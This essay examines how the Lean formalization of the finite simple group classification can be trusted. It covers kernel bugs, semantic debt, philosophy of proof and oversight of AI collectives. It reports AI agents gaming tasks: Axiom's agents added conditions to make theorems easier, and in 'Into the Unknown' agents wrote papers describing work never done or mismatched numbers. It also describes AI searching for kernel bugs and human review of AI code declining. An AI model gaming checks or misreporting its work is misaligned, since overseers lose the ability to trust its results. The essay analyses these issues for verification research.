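Independent constructions can test for both kinds of mistake. A month before Axiom's release, Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, presented formal constructions of 15 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, with proofs of their orders and simplicity that do not assume the classification. For instance, Höhn constructs the largest Mathieu group, which has 244,823,040 elements, as the symmetry group of an error-correcting code. One could try to prove in Lean that this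 group is *isomorphic* to the one of the same name in Tau Ceti, meaning that the two are the same apart from the names of their elements. If the proof succeeded, an error could remain only if both definitions described the same wrong group.

Höhn notes that a finite simple group's order and its number of classes of conjugate involutions together determine the group, so comparing these two numbers would be quicker than constructing a direct isomorphism. The order alone is nearly always enough. One exception is the alternating group on eight letters, which has the same order, 20,160, as PSL₃(4), a group of three-by-three matrices. The alternating group has two classes of involutions, those that swap two pairs of letters and those that swap four, while PSL₃(4) has only one. The other exceptions all belong to two infinite families of Lie type. A proof that a group is simple and has the right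 order is therefore enough to identify it as a particular sporadic group. But mathematicians know this only because of the classification, so someone who doubts that theorem should prefer a direct isomorphism.

Höhn's catalogue did not yet include eleven of the sporadic groups, among them the Monster, so it could test only part of the list.

### Compiling the code

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

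The classification's code is more than three times as long. Most mathematicians will have to rely on others' reports that it compiles, though any group with a large enough machine can compile it themselves.

The result of a check can also change with the version of Lean. On Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model, *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that support claims on the site. Two of the files had stopped compiling under the newest release, although nobody had changed them. The site's agents also found and corrected 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved, an error that compiling the files would not have exposed.

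### Missing proofs and extra axioms

Code can compile without proving its main theorem. Lean lets an author write *sorry* in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, such as that every finite simple group is on the list, and then prove the classification from it in one line.

Fortunately, Lean has a command that prints every axiom behind a theorem. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

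- two statements that imply each other count as equal;
- one can choose an element from any nonempty collection;
- objects that a quotient treats as the same become equal in it.

A *sorry* appears in the printout as an additional axiom. The printout does not include conditions in the theorem itself, such as those Axiom's agents added to make their tasks easier. Lecture slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, warn that "sorry-free" is not "assumption-free", because a theorem may depend on a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, the statement "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such primes.

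*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the second category. This is sensible even if the AI has no intent to mislead, because a check designed to catch careless mistakes may miss a shortcut that a program finds by trying thousands of them. The manual recommends the comparator tool, which compares the theorem the code proves with a trusted copy of the statement, but the person who wants the result still has to make sure that copy is correct.

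### When the kernel is wrong

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no *sorry* and Lean's kernel accepted it.

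In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains what happened. The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Putting something invalid there made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), the bug could also get a false proof past comparator.

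Users who want more assurance can run a proof through a second checker. The best known, nanoda, is a separate program written in another programming language. A week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the Collatz disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over the relevant code. A second checker, like a second proof of the classification, is useful only to the extent that it does not repeat the mistakes of the first.

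The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubted that second checkers were worth using. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. The mistakes were found by deliberately searching for bugs, not while proving a theorem, so Paulson's remark may still have been true of ordinary use. But they are good evidence that an up-to-date second checker would help against a program looking for weaknesses.

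By October Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these kernels, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof means that con-leche's checking method cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. It does not rule out errors in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and prove that the translation was faithful.

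*Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts how mathematicians used the proof checker con-leche in November to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. An undetected kernel bug is now a small worry for most proofs, but the largest proofs remain a problem. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura warns that the present way of running external kernels does not scale to developments of tens of millions of lines, the size of the classification.

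These bugs were all programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had shown that this logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory, extended with an axiom about very large infinite sets, is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved more: Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. One can encode a finite group as a whole number, so if the classification has a valid Lean proof, it also has a proof in this set theory.

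### Two checked proofs that seem to disagree

Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if the groups have two properties. The first, called ICC, requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is a technical form of rigidity. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models. The disproof is 37,000 lines of Lean that construct two different groups with the same algebra and prove that both groups have both properties.

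J. L. Nielsen in Kansas objected the next day, according to a Chinese technology report (梦晨, 2026, *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*). Nielsen argued that one of the two groups has neither property. If an element other than the identity commutes with the whole group, its only conjugate is itself, so the group is not ICC. Nielsen believes that OpenAI's group has such elements, and that the lemmas meant to prove ICC concern a related object instead.

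Nielsen wrote these objections in Lean too, and that code compiles. If the kernel is sound, two Lean proofs cannot contradict each other, so they must concern different groups or use different definitions. Nielsen suggests three explanations:

- OpenAI's definition of property (T) may not match Kazhdan's;
- a proof for part of the group may have been credited to the whole;
- the group in the code may not be the one that OpenAI's accompanying notes describe.

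In the third case the notes would need correcting, but the disproof could still be right.

Nielsen, or anyone else, could test this directly by importing OpenAI's code and trying to prove that the group in its final theorem contains an element, other than the identity, with only finitely many conjugates. A successful proof would mean that either the code's definition of ICC is wrong or the kernel has another bug. According to 梦晨, Nielsen had followed the ICC argument through the code but conceded that how far it applied depended on how two parts of the construction fit together. Nielsen had also not checked whether the second group is ICC.

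In mid-September, Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the abstract of Nielsen's paper, which maintains that the conjecture is still open. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly, and the dispute seems unresolved. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's disproof is more likely to be right, because Nielsen has not shown that the group in the objections is the one in OpenAI's theorem. But that depends on whether OpenAI's definitions are faithful, which the kernel cannot confirm. Nielsen's paper also cites an audit of five widely used sets of Lean test problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including statements with counterexamples and theorems with no content, all of which had passed Lean's checks.

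### Semantic debt

Someone who wants only the final theorem of the classification can concentrate on its 5,600 lines of definitions, but anyone who borrows a lemma from the middle of the proof also has to trust every definition that the lemma uses. Libraries made for reuse therefore need far more review in proportion to their size. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

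Jin-Cheng Guu, of the University of Alberta, reused Axiom's code within weeks of its release to prove a theorem of moonshine, the link between the Monster and number theory. The theorem says the Monster is the full symmetry group of an infinite algebraic structure, and that a function from number theory, minus 744, gives the dimensions of the structure's parts. This explains a famous coincidence, 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, in which the first number comes from the function and the other two from the Monster.

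Guu's formal theorem takes three lines, but its meaning depends on definitions in two large repositories, Axiom's and another on structures of this kind. The repositories used different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so Guu first had to update one. They also described the Griess algebra, from which Griess constructed the Monster, in different coordinates. Guu had to translate between the two and prove that the translation preserved the algebra's multiplication. The result is some evidence that Axiom defined the Monster correctly, which Höhn's catalogue could not yet provide. However, the two definitions are not fully independent, because both rely on the Griess algebra.

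Guu uses the term *semantic debt* for what builds up when people keep reusing definitions and theorems whose meaning nobody has checked. The code still compiles, but its users gradually lose track of what they can claim. Guu gives a real example of a theorem whose name doesn't match its content. A later version of the second repository includes a formalization of Conway and Norton's moonshine conjecture, which links each element of the Monster to a group from number theory. The Lean theorem shows only that suitable groups exist, not that they are the ones Conway and Norton listed. One step needed to connect the theorem with the usual definitions appears only on paper.

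Corrections can create more checking to do. Suppose someone fixes a faulty definition in Axiom's code. A project that stays with the old version keeps the error, while one that upgrades may still compile even though its theorems now mean something different. Its users need to know which results have changed, and they can't learn that from a successful build.

Guu proposes having maintainers with enough expertise to review each change, explain its consequences and take responsibility for the versions they support. Mathlib essentially works this way, but Guu doubts that later users could easily check whether maintainers had done the job well. Users would have to trust them, much as readers of a journal trust its referees. Demand for such maintainers may soon far exceed supply. Axiom has released a second library, with some 16 million lines of algebraic geometry, for people and AI agents to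 reuse, and Hales mentions a project that invites mathematicians to imagine a trillion lines. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean experts, supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Reviewers can reduce the burden by turning some of their judgments into theorems. The Flyspeck team did this by proving a property that only π has. Reviewers could likewise prove that two constructions of a sporadic group are isomorphic. If someone later changed one of the definitions so that it gave a different group, the proof would no longer compile in Lean. Axiom's new library also helps, because every Lean declaration links to the passage it formalizes in a text that mathematicians wrote and already use. A reviewer can then compare the two without first searching through hundreds of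 papers. For the sporadic groups, specialists could start with the 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti, each checking one group.

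## Who knows a theorem whose proof no one person can survey?

Nobody has read the whole proof of the classification, either in the journals or in Lean. Yet mathematicians say they know that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s, starting with the four color theorem, about whether anyone can know a theorem whose whole proof no one has read, and if so, whether that knowledge belongs to individual mathematicians or only to their community.

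### The four-color theorem

Four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 with the help of a computer. Like the proof of the classification, theirs starts from the smallest counterexample. Suppose this map has a region with only three neighbors. If we remove the region, four colors are enough for the smaller map that remains. The three neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one for the missing region, so the original map was not a counterexample.

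Every map has a region with at most five neighbors, and in 1879 Alfred Kempe published an attempted proof of the four-color theorem with an argument for each possible number of neighbors. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found that the argument for five neighbors fails, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Appel and Haken instead listed 1,482 larger arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in a smallest counterexample, and had a computer check that none can.

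The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. As Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, a traditional proof is convincing, formalizable and *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and check it. Nobody could survey the four-color proof in a lifetime. Belief in it therefore depends partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as belief in an experimental result depends on the instruments. Tymoczko concluded that the four-color theorem was the first theorem mathematicians knew *a posteriori* (partly from experience) rather than *a priori* (by reasoning alone).

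O. Bradley Bassler later distinguished two senses of "survey". A proof is *locally surveyable* if someone can check each step, and *globally surveyable* if someone can see how the steps together prove the theorem. The referees of the Kepler proof could see how its parts fitted together, but they could not check the calculations. Specialists could check individual articles of the classification, but hardly anyone except Gorenstein had a view of the whole. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that Tymoczko gave Feit and Thompson's odd-order paper, which is less than 2 percent of the classification, as an example of a very long proof that was still surveyable.

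Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. He argued that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a reader cannot follow it, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that relying on experience was not new, because people already do so in any long calculation. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

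Teller is right that a proof does not become a different kind of thing when it gets too long to read. But this doesn't explain how anyone knows that a correct proof exists, which was Tymoczko's main concern. Prawitz's point is more helpful because it separates the source of our knowledge from its certainty. Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that relying on a machine does not make mathematics an experimental science. In his example, extensive calculations suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof.

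### Relying on machines and on other people

In 1998 Tyler Burge argued that we can know a theorem a priori from a computer's proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes this as an extension of his earlier argument that we may accept what other people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. Anyone who works through a long deduction has to remember earlier results, but Burge held that this doesn't make the conclusion empirical. Memory keeps those results available but "adds no force to a justification", as he put it in a passage quoted in Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*. He thought that hearing or reading someone else's words plays the same role.

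Lean users had a reason for doubt in July 2026, when the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. They responded by fixing the bug and running other checkers, whose results are evidence from experience. Burge could reply that this evidence only removes the doubt, and that the original entitlement still provides the justification. That may be so, but it is an odd result if a user who has never heard of the bug needs less evidence than an expert.

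In 1985, John Hardwig asked what follows when experts depend on one another. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He argued that either people can know something without having the evidence for it themselves, or only the group knows it.

Group theorists relied on one another for results they could not check. In 1970 Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein published a 260-page paper, and Paul Fong, who reviewed it for *Mathematical Reviews*, admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter. Asked about this by an interviewer in 1981, he answered, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call this kind of reliance *opaque dependence*, a term they take from Susann Wagenknecht. Colleagues knew that Walter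 tended to make small errors, but nobody seems to have noticed the false step in his 1986 proof until Axiom's agents found it.

### Proof as a social process

If mathematicians often can't check each other's work, they must have some other reason to trust it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argue that a proof is a message, and that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem through what others do with it. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers put it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. If the theorem survives all this, the community considers it true.

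They give the example of two teams, one American and one Japanese, who published contradictory results about the same topological object. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third team obtained the American result by a different proof. Opinion shifted toward that result, and the Japanese team withdrew to reconsider, although nobody had found an error in its proof.

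The classification received only some of this treatment. Mathematicians used the theorem constantly, but few put its proof in their own terms, and using it did not reveal the gap in the quasithin case.

De Millo and colleagues were mainly attacking the formal verification of computer programs. They thought it would fail because nobody would read the verifications, and they predicted that an automatic verifier's message for a real-life program would "never read 'VERIFIED.'" Con-leche, the proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent, is a counterexample, although it has a much more neatly defined task than the French railway payroll they mention, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. In comments on his 1979 reply, *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport says the article made excellent observations but complains that it compared a reasonable approach without verification with a version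 of verification that only naive people defended.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to assume that a formal proof is worthless unless people read it, since formal checking has exposed errors that readers had missed for decades. But they were right that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one has to be informal. Someone must still compare the Lean definitions of the sporadic groups with the usual ones, for example.

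### What can a group know?

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing its proof. One can learn that a theorem is true from a reliable source. To know the proof, one must understand its main steps and be able to carry them out. By the standards of working mathematicians, no individual has ever known the proof of the classification. The claim that group theorists know it as a group could mean three things:

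- every member knows the whole proof (the *distributive* reading);
- the group knows it as a single agent with its own beliefs and intentions (the *collective* reading);
- different members know different parts, which add up to the whole (the *cumulative* reading).

The distributive reading is plainly false. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell also reject the collective one, because group theorists were never organized enough to form a single agent. They take from Margaret Gilbert the less demanding idea that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to it. Group theorists seem to have reached such a consensus by about 1980, after conferences in Durham and Santa Cruz. But a group can jointly accept a statement that nobody has proved, so joint acceptance is not enough for knowledge.

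That leaves the cumulative reading. NASA, for example, knew how to build a space shuttle although no single employee did, because one person could design the software, another could make the fuel, and so on. For the classification, each part of the proof must have members who understand it, and others must know how the parts fit together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists knew the proof in this sense in 2004, provided every contributor still understood their own part.

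This is a lot to assume, because Brauer, Suzuki and Gorenstein were dead by then. The paper suggests in a footnote that we could count dead members as part of the community if no living person understood some part of the proof, but dead members can't explain or repair an argument.

Errors are a further difficulty, since nobody can know a theorem on the basis of an incorrect proof. In 2004 the proof still lacked some covering groups of M22 and still contained Walter's false step. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell consider a weaker standard, *fixability*, which a proof meets if experts could easily correct its errors without substantial new mathematics. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) similarly describes flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the overall plan was robust.

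The quasithin gap was not fixable in this sense. The M22 gap probably was, and so was Walter's error, since first-generation methods were enough to repair it. But people cannot tell whether an error is fixable until they find it, so even if the group knew the proof in 2004, it could not be sure that it did.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell published their paper in 2021, but one can extend the comparison to the Lean proof.

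| What group knowledge requires | 1983 | 2004 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member knows the proof | No | No | No |
| The group jointly accepts the theorem | Yes, though the proof was incomplete | Yes | Yes |
| Members know parts that add up to the proof | No, because nobody had a complete quasithin proof | Yes, if living experts understood every part and could fix the errors | Doubtful, because fewer of the experts are left and people have not read most of the Lean proof |

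### Knowing that the theorem is true

An individual might know that the classification is true without knowing the proof. Before 2026, group theorists often defended this by saying that so many people had worked on the problem that someone would have noticed a serious error or a missing group. In the same way, we can know that two countries are not at war because we would have heard if they were.

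The absence of a reported error is stronger evidence that the proof is correct if people have checked it well. Suppose we initially think a serious error is as likely as not. If group theorists had a 90 percent chance of finding and reporting one, their silence lowers the probability of an error to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, it falls only to 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47 percent.

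Few people were rereading the long papers, and mathematicians don't systematically publish the errors they find. A missing group would have been no easier to notice. David Goldschmidt once asked John Thompson to imagine that St. Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a group the classification had missed. Thompson said he would have "absolutely" no chance of finding it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists around 1980 may have been justified in believing the proof had no serious errors, but that they could not have known it. They leave open whether anyone knew it later.

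Lean changes this because the argument no longer depends on whether enough people were looking for errors. Someone can now know that the theorem is true if they have good reason to trust the kernel, the definitions and the reports that the code compiles. Most mathematicians will still depend on others for all three, much as readers who learned of the Higgs boson depended on the physicists at CERN.

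In 2021 Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argued that anyone who requires a proof to be surveyable must drop the requirement, apply it to groups instead of individuals, or deny that anyone has proved the classification. They recommended applying it to groups. That works fairly well for the journal articles, which specialists could survey between them. It doesn't work for 43.1 million lines of Lean that no group has surveyed, so for formal proofs it seems better to drop the requirement.

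### Understanding why

We can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, held that "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding" (epigraph to Bessis 2026, *The fall of the theorem economy*). In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that the controversy over the four-color theorem arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

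Many mathematicians would still like a proof of the four color theorem that does not use a computer. Carsten Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he would too, although he is one of six researchers who posted a new computer proof in March 2026, based on 8,202 arrangements. But mathematicians can evidently learn from a proof they cannot survey, since this one revealed previously unknown structure in maps and led to a faster way to color them. The number of steps for n regions grows like n log n, compared with n² for the 1997 method. For a million regions, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

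Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, thinks the profession gives too much credit for theorems and too little for ideas. In one of his papers, the hard part was finding the right definitions. Once he had them, he knew the main theorem was true, and he never wrote out the hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries. Other mathematicians adopted his definitions, and a 700-page book later supplied many of the missing details.

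This example shows how valuable a definition can be, but it also resembles the quasithin case, in which experts were confident of a result that nobody had fully written up. Bessis says that he announced another theorem on a slide, and that claiming it left others with no incentive to write out the proof. Mason's announcement may well have had the same effect.

Recent AI proofs have the opposite weakness. Buzzard writes in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that the deepest of them often come with a Lean proof, so they are almost certainly correct, but give little clue to where the new ideas are. He cites Peter Scholze's complaint about the discovery of elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31: "We didn't *learn* anything really." An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent rational solutions it has. The people who found an earlier curve of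 rank 29 explained the geometry behind it, but the newer curves came with only their equations.

Still, there is a strong case that certified truth is valuable in itself. Malle and Späth needed a complete list of finite simple groups to prove McKay's conjecture for the prime 2, and insight into the known groups would not have made up for a missing one. Insight can also mislead. Kempe's argument for the four-color theorem was so elegant that Heawood was reluctant to report its flaw. Yet Kempe's method of swapping colors became central to later proofs of the theorem, so mathematicians gained lasting understanding from a flawed proof.

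For most of the classification's history, mathematicians could certify a proof only by understanding it, so they had little reason to choose between the two goals. A 2005 article in Science suggested that computers might take over certification and separate it from explanation. This has now happened, but mathematicians still want explanations. Axiom's mathematicians looked for a shorter way around Walter's error even after Lean had verified the theorem.

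## What do these cases show about checking the work of many AIs?

The Flyspeck team could accept lemmas from people it had never met, and Axiom could use agents that sometimes took shortcuts, because a kernel checked every step of the result. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. This suggests a way to rely on an *AI collective*, meaning many AI agents working in parallel on parts of one task, without trusting any of the agents. It depends on three conditions:

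- people can state the goal exactly;
- the work splits into parts with explicit interfaces, so that everyone knows what each part may assume and what it must deliver;
- a small program that people have good reason to trust checks every step.

Flyspeck and Axiom's project largely met all three conditions. The original classification had an exact goal, but many of its interfaces were known only to Gorenstein, and its checkers were busy referees. Outside mathematics, some software work comes closest to meeting the conditions.

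### Proofs about software

Programmers often test a library, which is code that other programs reuse, by *fuzzing* it, or feeding it huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find crashes but can't rule them out. There are 2⁸⁰ possible ten-byte inputs alone, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

A proof can cover every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes such proofs, which its model Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 existing fuzz tests, the proof establishes that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without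 a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks, during which Claude found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

This work meets the three conditions well, but its goal is so narrow that a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. The proofs also describe a simplified computer, with a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a program that does one thing at a time. Most laptops and phones have other processors, so they run differently compiled versions of the code, which may contain errors introduced by the compiler. A library could still crash in a function that its fuzz test never calls.

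Google DeepMind's agents proved stronger properties of code from the messaging app Signal. One is *forward secrecy*, meaning that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. These lines state the security properties and describe what each processor instruction does. Reading them at one line a minute would take a person about 433 hours, more than four times as long as reading the definitions behind the classification. The proofs cover only a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

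Software can also do what its specification requires and still be unsafe. Suppose a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when the first few letters are right, so an attacker who times it precisely can work out the password one letter at a time. Programmers call this kind of leak a *side channel*. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that the code in a cryptographic library gives correct results. The proofs don't cover side channels, which the library's developers look for by testing the compiled code.

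The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, which compiled Lean programs depend on.

For reasons like these, Keles argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people should name the properties someone has proved instead of talking about "formally verified software". When verification took years, researchers had little reason to prove something trivial, and their colleagues examined the results closely. Agents can now produce far more proofs than those colleagues could examine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the difficult part is now choosing what to prove and how to model the system, rather than writing the proof.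 They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the Signal project supports it. Its prover agents worked on their own, while people guided the agent that wrote the specifications and had to approve what it wrote.

Theorem Labs is more optimistic. Its *lf-lean* proposes that people write one program to generate the specifications for a whole class of tasks, so that the amount of human oversight stays the same however many tasks the agents complete. This works when one rule fits every task. For example, every translation of a theorem from Rocq to Lean must match the original, and no program may crash during fuzz testing. But no single rule describes what both a payroll program and a messaging app should do, so someone still has to specify each one.

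### Research with no exact goal

Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a research paper good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope without an exact goal. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

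Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate credit for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents were weakest at deciding what would count as an answer. They began with sensible hypotheses, many of them close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this "proof by example". Lean would have rejected the same step in a proof, because proving that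 something does not exist requires an argument covering every case. In empirical research, a reviewer has to judge how many cases are enough.

The experiment also tested AI review, using a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and judged it as a conference referee would. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues note that because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognized bad research or rejected everything.

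Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so the result is not limited to one system. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

A larger experiment had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories contributed unpublished ideas for follow-up studies and set conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114, usually because they described work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that didn't match its own records. Such misrepresentation is not inevitable, since Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cases of it.

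The integrity check shows that part of the mathematical method carries over to research. A reviewer can compare a number in a paper with the record of the experiment without deciding whether the experiment was worth doing. An AI collective could be required to pass such checks before an expert reads its work. The expert would still have to make the judgments that Kirgis's agents failed at.

### Code that fewer people read

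Most commercial software falls between a proof and a research paper. A program has to run and work with other programs, but usually nobody has specified exactly what it should do. Companies rely on code review, in which colleagues read a proposed change, called a *pull request*, before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, and they reached that target ten months later. The study also made a more cautious estimate of AI's effect, comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and allowing for trends that affected everyone. By this measure, AI increased output about 1.5 times.

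Total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Since the total also more than tripled, the company had roughly nine times as many pull requests without human review as before. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

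The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures count only problems that somebody noticed soon afterwards. By the same standard, the classification would have looked sound for most of the 1980s. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

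Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in a set of AI research projects, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor appropriate weight, so it may have more to do with who writes the code than with AI. However, for "fleet operators", presumably people who each run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and another in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. These two findings are compatible if people leave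 much AI-written code unread but review the rest carefully.

Some developers want to stop reading the code that AIs write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The rule is reasonable for the inside of a Lean proof, because Lean's kernel checks it. No kernel checks ordinary code, so the company has to rely on tests and AI reviewers that may miss the same problems as the agents that wrote the code.

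### Honest mistakes and shared ones

The roughly one hundred mathematicians who proved the classification made mistakes, but they had different teachers, methods and habits. Someone who distrusted one of Walter's calculations could ask a colleague who would approach it differently. Copies of one AI model have had identical training, so if one copy accepts a false lemma, a second copy reviewing it may well accept it too.

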